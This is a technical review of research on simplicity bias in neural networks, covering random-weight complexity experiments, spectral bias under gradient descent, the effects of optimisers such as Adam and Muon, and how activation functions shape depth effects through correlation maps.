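In "Neural Redshift" (2024), Teney and colleagues moved from Boolean functions to continuous ones and tested many more components. They reject two common explanations of generalisation. They argue that gradient descent cannot be the whole explanation, because networks found without it also generalise. They also argue that generalisation cannot be a property of every nonlinear architecture, because engineers have spent decades keeping the designs that work, so the surviving designs are not a fair sample. The title refers to the physical effects that shift an observed signal towards lower frequencies.

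Their procedure starts by drawing every bias term uniformly between −1 and 1 and every weight uniformly between −s and s, where

s = α × √(6 / (n_in + n_out)).

Here n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. With α = 1, this is the range that Glorot and Bengio proposed for initialising networks. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, it gives s ≈ 0.22. Teney and colleagues then score the network's outputs on their 64 × 64 grid by Fourier, polynomial and LZ complexity.

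The networks had one to six layers. The factor α ranged from 1 to 10 for ReLU and similar activation functions, but up to 20 for sine, 30 for a Gaussian bump and 50 for tanh. Almost all the random ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight magnitude. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight magnitude increased.

Many of these weights are far larger than those normally used to start training. Teney and colleagues reply that large activations inside a trained network have the same effect as large weights. When they trained networks to reproduce a photograph, the average weight magnitude hardly changed, but the distribution developed a long tail of large weights. This tail makes the extreme settings more relevant than they first appear, but it does not show that a trained tanh network typically reaches the equivalent of α = 50.

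Their classification of components is as follows.

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU-like activations | Width | Other activations |
| Small weights or activations | Magnitude of bias terms | Large weights or activations |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplicative interactions |

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Multiplicative interactions multiply one internal signal by another, as gates and attention layers do.

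The effects in the table depend on one another. Depth raises complexity sharply with tanh but barely with ReLU, and residual connections largely cancel the effect of depth. In the Boolean experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues, ReLU networks with five or eight layers even computed simpler functions than those with two.

Width does not change what a network computes by default, although a wider network can express more functions after training. Teney and colleagues explain that the contributions of a layer's units average out to something that does not depend on the number of units. This agrees with Gaussian process theory, in which the kernel settles to a fixed form once the layers are wide.

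The entry for bias terms seems to conflict with earlier results. Mingard and colleagues found that large bias terms push a Boolean perceptron towards constant functions, and Yang and Salman calculated that the bias variance changes the share of each degree. The results may differ partly because the experiments measure different things. Adding a constant to a continuous output doesn't change its waves, but if the output is thresholded to 0 or 1, the same constant can push every output past the threshold and make the function constant.

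### The three propositions

Teney and colleagues state their proposal formally. Let C be a measure of complexity, F the target function, f̄ a network with random weights, and f* a trained network with the same architecture.

1. Networks are biased towards functions of a particular level of complexity, which the architecture determines.
2. This level is visible in random-weight networks. For every architecture and every weight distribution there is a number c such that C(f̄) = c with very high probability, and C(f*) = g(c), where g is a monotonic function.
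3. A network generalises when this level matches the target. For two architectures with preferred levels c₁ and c₂, if |C(F) − g(c₁)| < |C(F) − g(c₂)|, then f₁* performs better than f₂*.

Taken literally, these statements are too strong. The function g does not include the training data, yet in the photograph experiment ReLU networks started simple and became more complex as they fitted the image. Teney and colleagues describe the learned function as departing from the preferred level just enough to fit the training points, so g must at least vary with the task. They call g unknown, so it is hard to refute anything in the second proposition except the direction of the effect.

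Teney and colleagues also found exceptions to the matching rule. On tasks with complex targets, some activation functions failed even after the researchers had tuned the complexity. They conclude that a match is helpful but not sufficient.

Some commentators dispute the need for a match. They argue that an architecture only has to favour simpler fits, and training will settle on the simplest function that the data allows. This view and the matching rule lead to similar predictions when data is plentiful. But when data is scarce and the target is complex, the simplest function that fits will usually be wrong. In that situation, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks fitted the training set but failed on new examples, while some networks with a higher preferred complexity succeeded. This result favours the matching rule, at least for the artificial tasks they used.

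### A network without a preferred frequency

To show that a network can lack the bias altogether, Teney and colleagues built one that computes

f(x) = Σ a_k × sin(k·x + b_k).

In one network with a single hidden layer of sine activations, each hidden unit has a fixed frequency k, and only the amplitude a_k and phase b_k of its wave can change. When the weights are random, the amplitudes come from the same distribution at every frequency, so the network's spectrum is flat and its functions look like white noise, however large or small the weights are.

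Gradient descent can train this network easily. Given 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph (about 1,600), it reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random. This is because when all the waves have equal weight, values at different grid points are uncorrelated, so the known pixels carry no information about the missing ones. Teney and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that guess-and-check finds networks that generalise if the architecture is an ordinary multilayer perceptron, but not if it is this one.

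The example shows that neither sine units nor gradient training guarantees generalisation. It is less informative about networks in general, because nobody would choose fixed, equally weighted frequencies for a task that requires generalisation. The deep erf network is a better counterexample because its design is standard except for its depth and weight variance.

### A weak bias in every multilayer perceptron

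A reply to all this comes from Yang and Salman's own paper. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for any multilayer perceptron on Boolean inputs coded as −1 and 1,

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The theorem holds for every activation function, depth and weight variance, and for both the NTK and the kernel of the random-weight network. The proof uses the fact that both kernels are sums of powers of the similarity between two inputs, with no negative coefficients. Each power satisfies the two chains of inequalities, so any such sum does too.

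The guarantee has three gaps:

- It does not compare even degrees with odd ones. In an erf network without bias terms, μ₀ is zero and μ₇ is positive, so the network can compute the parity of seven inputs but never a constant.
- It allows the eigenvalues within each chain to be equal, which is exactly what happens in the 32-layer erf network.
- It concerns single products, not the total for a degree. In that same network the 35 products of degree 3 together have 55% of the variance, against 11% for the seven linear functions.

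The theorem still implies that, in the infinite-width limit, no multilayer perceptron can favour a product of five inputs over a product of three, although one can treat them equally.

Teney and colleagues claim that one can build architectures with a bias towards any level of complexity. Their scores measure the complexity of the typical function that a random-weight network computes, which is closer to the complexity prior P(K) than to P(f), the probability of each individual function. A tanh network that nearly always computes complex functions may therefore still give each simple function a higher probability than each complex one. Heatmaps of average complexity cannot show whether it does.

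The weak bias also becomes stronger as the number of inputs grows. Yang and Salman proved that for a fixed network and a large number of inputs d, μ_k shrinks in proportion to 1/d^k, so each extra degree reduces μ_k for a single product by roughly a factor of d. They obtained the same scaling for inputs spread over a sphere or drawn from a Gaussian. A small image of 576 pixels has several hundred billion products of up to five inputs, far more than the number of examples in any image dataset of the time. The scaling does not change the result for the deep erf network in the seven-input experiment, but it suggests that experiments with few inputs may understate how strongly ordinary networks favour low degrees.

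### What "inherent" could mean

Some commentators on "Neural Redshift" reply that it is easy to design an architecture with a poor bias and that nobody had thought otherwise. This is partly right, since the Oxford group had accepted erf as an exception in 2019. But Berchenko called the bias universal, and the Oxford group's general argument was not limited to ReLU networks. The dispute is partly about the word "inherent", which can mean at least three things.

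If "inherent" means "true of every neural network", the claim that neural networks have an inherent simplicity bias is false, because the deep erf network and the Fourier network are counterexamples. Only Theorem 4.1, which has gaps, and the bound from algorithmic information theory still support a general bias, and the bound allows a network to have no bias.

The claim that the bias is inherent holds up much better if "inherent" means "true of the networks people commonly use". Random-weight ReLU networks favour simple functions by every measure in these experiments, and GELU networks behave similarly. Teney and colleagues agree, and suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they produce this bias. In slides for the paper, they conclude more narrowly that simplicity bias is not a property of all architectures, which the Oxford group could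 accept. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) still describes the bias more broadly, as a tendency of modern networks to prefer simple functions even before training.

Some networks in use are still exceptions. Engineers choose sine activations for networks that store a single image or a three-dimensional scene, where fine detail matters. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find their own activation functions. The best ones for images were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU, but those for several other types of task gave the networks a bias towards more complex functions. The paper's summary attributes the simplicity bias to ReLU activations alone, whereas the 2024 paper also credited residual connections and layer normalisation.

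In its weakest sense, a simplicity bias means that a network's functions tend to be simpler than functions drawn uniformly at random. Almost any network has this bias. Even the deep erf network with inputs coded as −1 and 1 has it, because its functions are odd, so 64 outputs determine all 128. The same network with inputs coded as 0 and 1 has no such bias that Yang and Salman's experiment could detect, and the Fourier network lacks it by design. But this bias alone is weak evidence of good generalisation. Someone who knows only that a function is odd can work out the output for the opposite of each training input, but must guess the rest.

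### Which weights count as random

These claims all also depend on the distribution of the weights. Teney and colleagues compare the choice of distribution to picking points with Cartesian or polar coordinates. If points are drawn uniformly from a disc, about a quarter of them fall within half the radius, but if the radius and angle are drawn uniformly, about half do. Similarly, reparameterising a network's weights and drawing the new parameters uniformly changes the prior over functions, even though the network can still compute exactly the same functions.

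An architecture's bias always depends on assumptions about its weights. For example, in a network with one input and one hidden layer of sine units, each unit contributes a wave whose frequency is the unit's input weight. The network computes only smooth functions if the input weights lie between −1 and 1, and only rapidly oscillating ones if they lie between 50 and 51. One could also make a ReLU network compute mostly complex functions by drawing its weights from a small region around a complex solution. The second proposition of Teney and colleagues reflects this, because c depends on both the architecture and the distribution of the weights. But in their summary, they attribute the preferred level to the architecture alone.

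In wide networks, the result should be somewhat stable across the distributions that people might reasonably choose, in which the weights are independent and centred on zero. By the central limit theorem, only the variance of the weights matters in these networks, not the shape of their distribution. This argument fails if the variance is infinite, and in the first layer of a network with two inputs, where each unit adds up only two weighted terms and a bias.

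The variance itself matters much less for ReLU than for erf. In Yang and Salman's calculations for random-weight networks, each degree's share depends only on the ratio of the bias variance to the weight variance for ReLU, but on both variances separately for erf. The Boolean results of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which barely changed with the weight distribution, also came from ReLU networks.

Teney and colleagues state that Gaussian weights, weights drawn uniformly from a ball and long-tailed weights gave similar results. The appendix they cite covers trained networks and does not show this comparison, but it does include an indirect check. After training networks on the photograph, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys the learned arrangement but keeps the long-tailed distribution of magnitudes. ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while tanh, Gaussian and sine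 networks kept some of the complexity gained in training. This supports the claim for one kind of long-tailed distribution, in small networks with three hidden layers of 64 units.

The experiments were also limited in scale. The Fourier and polynomial scores need a full grid of points, and with 64 values per input, a grid for seven inputs would have 4.4 trillion points. For images, Teney and colleagues instead measured LZ complexity along random straight lines through the input space, which samples only a tiny part of the function. Most of their networks were small. They present simulations but no mathematical proof, though they say the analysis could be done analytically.

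Teney and colleagues also do not claim to have refuted the work on gradient descent. Gradient descent can reach complex functions even if simple ones fill most of the parameter space. They leave open whether the complex functions lie at isolated points, on islands or in connected regions.

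## The case that gradient descent supplies the simplicity

*SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, recounts that researchers at first attributed simplicity bias mainly to the training algorithm. On that view, the noise in SGD steers a network away from sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply, and towards flatter ones, which tend to go with simpler functions. Later work attributes the bias more to speed, because gradient descent reaches simple functions first and moves to complex ones only if the data and the training time require it.

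### Low frequencies first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves,

λ(z) = Σ A_i × sin(2πk_i z + φ_i),

with frequencies k_i = 5, 10, …, 50 and random phases φ_i. The network saw the target at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. As training went on, Rahaman and colleagues measured how much of each wave it had reproduced. It fitted the lowest frequency first and the others roughly in order. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, although fitting the large, fast waves first would have reduced the error more. Every step used all 200 points, so the noise of SGD cannot explain the result.

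The same tendency appeared on MNIST digits from two classes, after a wave was added to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise damaged performance on held-out images, but high-frequency noise hardly changed the best held-out score, because the network reached that score before it had learned the noise. In a related run, the network matched the clean labels of its training images at around the 200th step, and its error against those labels then rose as it fitted the noise. Stopping early therefore gave a simpler function than training to the end.

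### The eigenvalue account

The NTK explains the order for very wide networks trained on squared error. One splits the error into the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each component then shrinks independently of the others:

c_i(t) = c_i(0) × e^(−λ_i t),

where λ_i is the eigenvalue of component i and t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). Take two components with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. At t = 5, the first has shrunk to e^(−5), or 0.7% of its initial size, while the second is still at e^(−0.05), or 95%. The second needs until t = 500 to get down to 0.7%. If the first component is a slow wave and the second a fast one, the network will look for a long time as though it had learned only the slow wave.

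Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of finite width, given enough units and training examples. After T steps, the error in a group of leading components is at most about 2(1 − λ)^T times its starting value, plus a small constant, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue in the group. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves. Low-degree harmonics take fewer steps, examples and units to learn, and a network too narrow to fit all its training data can still learn them.

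The eigenvalues also affect the function the network has learned by the end of training. A very wide network ends up performing kernel regression with its initial kernel, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes. Kernel regression fits the training examples as far as possible with components that have large eigenvalues, so these components dominate its predictions between the examples.

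All of this assumes a fixed kernel. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under squared error the rule holds at each instant for a network of any width, if one uses the kernel at that instant. This extends the 2019 account to ordinary networks, but the account then predicts much less, because the rule does not determine how the kernel will change.

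### Training from small weights

The kernel changes a lot when training starts from very small weights. The error then often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. During a plateau, the network is near a saddle point, a weight setting where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some directions.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that each step from one saddle to the next adds one or a few effective units to the network. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, and a function is simple if a network with few units can compute it. For ReLU networks, that means a function with few kinks.

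Their argument begins with a symmetry. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one throughout training. Any setting of the weights at which the narrow network would stop learning also has counterparts in the wide network, and under mild conditions these are saddle points if the wide network can do better. The symmetry alone doesn't explain why training should pass close to these saddle points, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham find two mechanisms that do.

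In a two-layer linear network, the weights of all units grow exponentially along the directions in which inputs and outputs correlate, and they grow fastest where the correlation is strongest. Suppose the weights start at 0.0001 in every direction, and one correlation is twice as strong as the next. When the weights along the first direction have grown 10,000-fold, to 1, those along the second have grown only 100-fold, to 0.01. The network then behaves almost as if it had one hidden unit, and its loss barely falls until the weights along the second direction catch up.

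In a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax, the separation arises between heads. Each head's growth roughly follows the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is only at 0.083, so a lead of about 11% has grown to a factor of about twelve. The order of learning thus depends on the data in the linear network, but largely on the random initial weights in the attention layer. This matches simulations in which making all the correlations equally strong removed the intermediate plateaus from the linear network but not from the attention layer.

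Earlier papers had described parts of this account. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjectured that the training time for a target that depends on a few of d inputs grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2). The leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn to use at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, the conjecture implies that the second function takes about a hundred times longer to learn, although its formula is shorter. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks and Gaussian inputs. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proved, without assuming any particular structure in the data, that two-layer networks with small weights have a simplicity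 bias.

The theory still has large gaps. Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse training only for two-layer linear and quadratic models, and rely on simulations for ReLU and deep networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that the best route away from the first saddle is biased towards low rank in the deeper layers, but only suggests that further saddles follow. Tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, and networks with large random initial weights generally do not either. At intermediate weight magnitudes, the plateaus fade, but the simulated networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

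### The same network with a different optimiser

If gradient descent supplies the simplicity, replacing it should change how simple the solution is, even with the architecture and data held fixed. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tested this with SGD and Adam in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones.

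They first analysed points in a plane, with one class in a cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left cluster. For a two-layer ReLU network with a simplified loss and unlimited data, they proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam without its momentum terms learns a bent one. With 5,000 examples, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

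The gaps were much wider on tasks that offered both an easy cue and a harder one:

- **Coloured patch.** Handwritten zeros carried a red patch, and ones and twos a green one. The test images had the colours swapped.
- **Stacked images.** Each image had a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. The "worst group" is the combination of digit and vehicle on which the network did worst.
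- **Boolean rules.** A rule on eight inputs always gave the label, and a single other input had a correlation of 0.9 with it.

| Measurement | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch: test accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Coloured patch: agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Stacked images: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Stacked images: the same after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
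| Boolean rules: correlation with the eight-input rule after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Boolean rules: correlation with the one-input rule after refitting | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Adam weakened the preference for the easy cue in every test but did not remove it, since 14.2% accuracy on the worst group is still far below chance. The agreement figures partly reflect how much each network relied on the patch, because Vasudeva and colleagues computed them on the images with swapped colours.

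These results qualify an older finding. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported that when several features all predict the label perfectly, networks rely only on the simplest, whatever their optimiser, architecture or activation function. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, it also found that networks trained with SGD rely heavily on simple features even when complex ones predict the label slightly better. In the coloured-patch test, the patch predicted the label perfectly during training, yet both networks still classified most of the swapped images correctly, and the network trained with Adam got far more of them right than the one trained with SGD. The networks therefore did not rely entirely on the patch, and how much they relied on it depended on the optimiser.

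Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, departs further from gradient descent. The gradient for a table of weights is itself a table, and its singular values give the size of the step in each of several independent directions. Muon sets all these values to approximately 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the two optimisers on a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights. Gradient descent learns a direction of strength s in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, while a simplified Muon takes a time proportional to √s. For strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent needs about four times as long for the weak direction as for the strong one. Simplified Muon raises both together and finishes the weak one in half the time it needs for the strong one.

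Learning everything at once can prevent a network from finding a shared rule. In one experiment, a linear network had to learn the same four-number mapping from each of seven input sources to each of seven outputs, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. With SGD, it also got the other 35 right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings just as well but failed on the rest. In another experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which were not in the training data, nearly as well as steps of 2, but it did poorly when trained with full Muon.

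The Muon network also relied more on an easy cue in a third experiment, where each MNIST digit was marked with a single pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network's answer matched the digit more often, and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. On images without the pixel, SGD did better if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright. Gradient descent thus seems to favour whichever feature is strongest in the data, which may not be the one with the shortest description. All these experiments were small, taking only minutes on a single graphics processor. None measured LZ or Fourier complexity, so their results cannot be compared directly with those for random-weight networks.

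### What gradient descent takes from the architecture

The optimiser comparisons show that the algorithm changes the solution, but not that it creates the simplicity all the trained networks share. The eigenvalue account faces a more direct objection, because gradient descent learns functions with large eigenvalues faster, but the architecture, weight distribution and inputs determine which functions those are. If a kernel gave its largest eigenvalues to rapidly oscillating functions, the same algorithm would learn those first. The choice of activation function can raise the eigenvalues of such functions relative to those of smoother ones. The Fourier network of Teney and colleagues, which has no preferred frequency and did not generalise under gradient descent, is an extreme case.

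Rahaman and colleagues also found evidence for the other side. After training a network on sine waves, they moved its weights a short distance in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the function degraded much more than the low-frequency parts, and they concluded that the parameters behind high frequencies occupy a small volume of parameter space. The Oxford group makes a similar claim about complex functions in general. Spectral bias alone is therefore poor evidence for either side, because the same ReLU network has both a kernel that favours low frequencies and a parameter space in which low frequencies take up more volume.

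An experiment can separate the two sources by changing one and holding the other fixed. Guess-and-check does this by removing gradient descent. A less drastic test would keep the architecture and the initial weight distribution, which determine P(f), but rescale the gradient so that every component of the error shrinks at the same rate. If the trained networks still computed simple functions, differences in learning speed could not be the reason. Simplified Muon comes close to this test in linear networks, and the shared rule is lost there, which suggests that learning speed matters for at least some kinds of simplicity.

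Zhang, Wu and colleagues treat the speed of learning and the volume of weight settings that produce each function as separate quantities. In their derivation, training noise links the two by gradually shifting the kernel so that the network learns fastest in the directions with the most volume. The effect should grow with the noise and vanish without it. One could test this by adding varying amounts of fresh random noise to the target outputs during training, with everything else unchanged. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, but the noise from sampling small batches is not. The effect also cannot be the only source of spectral bias, since Rahaman and colleagues observed the bias in training runs without sampling noise.

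## Activation functions: why ReLU keeps the bias and tanh or sine can lose it

The choice of activation function affects both the prior P(f) and the kernel that determines what gradient descent learns first. In the random-weight networks of Teney and colleagues, as depth and weight magnitude increased, complexity stayed low with ReLU but rose steeply with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations. It rose slightly but stayed low with three relatives of ReLU: GELU, Swish (the input times a logistic function of itself) and SELU (a straight line for positive inputs and a curve that levels off for negative ones).

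Two properties of the activation function explain most of this pattern. How it responds as its input grows explains the effect of weight magnitude, and how it changes the similarity between two inputs explains most of the effect of depth.

### Larger weights

For any positive number α,

ReLU(αx) = α × ReLU(x).

This property is called scale equivariance. If a ReLU network has three weight matrices and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by a positive α multiplies the output by α³ at every input, because each layer contributes a factor of α. The function keeps its shape, and its complexity scores stay the same because LZ divides each function's own range into ten levels and the common factor cancels out of the Fourier ratio.

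Bias terms that stay fixed while the weights grow make this less exact. The network W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ becomes

α³ × [W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x + b₁/α) + b₂/α²) + b₃/α³].

Enlarging the weights therefore changes the shape of the function in the same way as shrinking the biases. Setting α = 10 has the same effect on the shape as dividing the biases of the three layers by 10, 100 and 1,000. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, a unit with weight w and bias b bends the function at x = −b/w. A bend at 0.5 would move to 0.05, but no new bends would appear. As α grows, the function approaches that of a network with no biases, whose output follows a straight line along every ray from the origin. Teney and colleagues enlarged the weights but not the biases, so this applies to their experiments.

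Other activation functions change shape when their input grows:

| Activation | Effect of multiplying the input by a large α |
|---|---|
| ReLU | The same function, α times as large |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Close to a multiple of ReLU |
| Tanh | Close to a sudden jump from −1 to 1 |
| Gaussian bump | A bump 1/α times as wide |
| Sine | A wave with α times the frequency |

GELU shows why the relatives of ReLU are only slightly sensitive to weight magnitude. Its formula is xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so GELU(αx) = α × xΦ(αx). For small α this is nearly a straight line, and for large α it is nearly α × ReLU(x). Larger weights can sharpen the corner, but once it is sharp they do little more than scale the output. With sine, by contrast, every increase in the weights raises the frequency.

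Because of scale equivariance, a random-weight ReLU network keeps its simplicity bias when its weights are scaled up, but the size of the initial weights can still affect what the network learns. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph, different initial weight magnitudes led to visibly different results. They had not expected this and attributed it to the difficulty of optimising a network that starts with large weights.

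*The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α leaves the network's initial function unchanged but can change how the network learns. If α is very large, gradient descent hardly moves the unit's bend and only adjusts the slope beyond it. If α is very small, moving the bends is an essential part of training.

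The activation function also affects how a trained network encodes a complex function. In preliminary experiments, Teney and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones. Early in the second phase, the tanh networks kept much more of the high frequencies than the ReLU networks did. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer between the two phases, the ReLU networks lost the high frequencies completely, but the tanh networks still showed them. Shuffling preserves only the magnitudes of the weights, so the tanh networks must have encoded part of the high frequencies in those magnitudes. Scale equivariance largely prevents a ReLU network from doing this.

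### Depth and the correlation map

Scale equivariance does not explain why adding layers has so little effect on ReLU networks. The correlation map does. Suppose that two inputs of equal length enter a very wide random-weight network without bias terms. At each unit of a layer, the first input produces a value u and the second a value v, before the activation function acts. Across the layer these pairs are jointly Gaussian with some correlation c. The activation function changes the similarity to

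c' = E[φ(u)φ(v)] / E[φ(u)²],

where E is the average over the units. This is one step of the kernel calculation in Yang and Salman, rescaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1.

For ReLU the average works out as

c' = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

ReLU networks usually use He scaling, which sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by its number of inputs. This keeps the signals the same size from layer to layer. It does not affect the formula for c', because ReLU is scale equivariant, so any common factor cancels.

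A ReLU layer makes unrelated inputs more alike because its outputs are never negative. Even when two lists of outputs are otherwise unrelated, both have a positive average.

Tanh with very large weights behaves differently. Nearly every unit outputs −1 or 1, so φ(u)φ(v) is 1 if u and v have the same sign and −1 if they do not. The signs differ with probability arccos(c)/π, which gives

c' = 1 − 2 arccos(c)/π = (2/π) arcsin c.

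Repeating the two formulas gives the following correlations.

| Activation | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Saturated tanh | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Saturated tanh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten ReLU layers map even unrelated inputs to similar outputs, which flattens the network's function. By contrast, after ten layers of saturated tanh units, similar inputs have nearly unrelated outputs, so the function changes abruptly. This is how the deep erf networks of Yang and Salman lose their simplicity bias. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly linear, so each layer leaves c' close to c and adding layers has much less effect. Complexity rises steeply only when a tanh network is deep and its weights are large.

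These outcomes correspond to the ordered and chaotic regimes. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues studied the transition between them in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), and Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues then examined how it affects training in *Deep Information Propagation* (2017). A network is in the ordered regime if the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is below 1, and in the chaotic regime if it is above 1. If two inputs have a correlation of 1 − δ, with δ very small, one layer multiplies δ by roughly this slope. Over 20 layers, a slope of 0.8 would shrink δ to about 1% of its original size, while a slope of 1.2 would make it about 38 times as large.

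For ReLU without biases, the slope is 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is exactly 1 at c = 1. The network is therefore on the boundary between the regimes, known as the edge of chaos. Inputs still converge, because the slope is below 1 everywhere else, but slowly. In a deep network, the gap 1 − c shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of layers, whereas in the ordered regime it shrinks exponentially.

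### Three regimes of depth

The correlation map gives the similarity of two inputs but does not directly show which frequencies make up the function. In *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) work out these frequencies for very wide networks with random weights and inputs on a sphere. They scale the weights so that every layer has a variance of 1, then divide the network's variance among spherical harmonics, whose degree acts as a frequency. Degree 0 is constant, degree 1 changes gradually from one side of the sphere to the other, and higher degrees have more, smaller patches.

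The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 again separates three cases:

- **Low disorder (slope below 1).** The function approaches a constant as layers are added, and its derivatives shrink exponentially.
- **Sparse (slope equal to 1).** The function approaches a constant, but its derivatives do not vanish. ReLU without biases belongs here.
- **High disorder (slope above 1).** The function does not approach a constant, and its derivatives grow exponentially. Tanh belongs here.

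Di Lillo and colleagues simulated ReLU and tanh networks with 500 units per layer on an ordinary sphere. The table gives the highest degree needed to account for a given share of the variance.

| Depth | ReLU: 99% | ReLU: 99.99% | Tanh: 50% | Tanh: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 36 | 3 | 9 |
| 40 | 3 | 48 | 15 | 59 |
| 60 | 2 | 52 | 77 | 287 |
| 80 | 1 | 59 | 399 | 1,339 |

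For ReLU, at least 99% of the variance lies in degrees 0 to 4 at every depth tested. At 80 layers, a constant and the three patterns of degree 1 are enough to cover that share, although the network has millions of weights. For tanh, the degree that covers half the variance rises about fivefold with every 20 layers beyond the first 20. The theory predicts this rate. With a variance of 1 in every layer, the slope for tanh is about 1.18, and each layer multiplies the typical degree by the square root of the slope, which gives a factor of about five over 20 layers.

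ReLU networks also have a guarantee that holds at every depth. On an ordinary sphere, the mean squared degree is at most 2, so at least 98% of the variance must lie below degree 10. If more than 2% were at degree 10 or above, where the squared degree is at least 100, that part alone would push the mean above 2. The bound rises with the input dimension, so the guarantee is weaker for higher-dimensional inputs.

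Low-degree polynomials describe the values of a ReLU network well but not its derivatives, so the network is simple in its typical values but much less so in how it responds to very small changes in the input. As layers are added, the function flattens while its average squared gradient stays the same, so the steep parts must become steeper and take up less of the sphere. Di Lillo and colleagues describe these parts as spikes. A low-degree polynomial would miss them, and they appear in the table as the slow rise in the degree needed for 99.99% of the variance. Low-degree polynomials describe the second derivative even less well, because it has no finite average size at the bends of a ReLU network.

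ReLU's position on the boundary also depends on leaving out the bias terms. If biases supply a tenth of the variance in every layer, the slope at c = 1 falls to 0.9 and the network moves into the low-disorder regime. This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that biases push networks towards constant functions.

Di Lillo and colleagues agree with Teney and colleagues about ReLU and tanh, but they seem to disagree about GELU and Gaussian bumps. The 2024 theory by Di Lillo and colleagues places GELU and wide enough Gaussian bumps in the low-disorder regime. In "Neural Redshift", by Teney and colleagues, depth slightly raises the complexity of GELU networks, and Gaussian bumps are among the functions whose complexity rises steeply.

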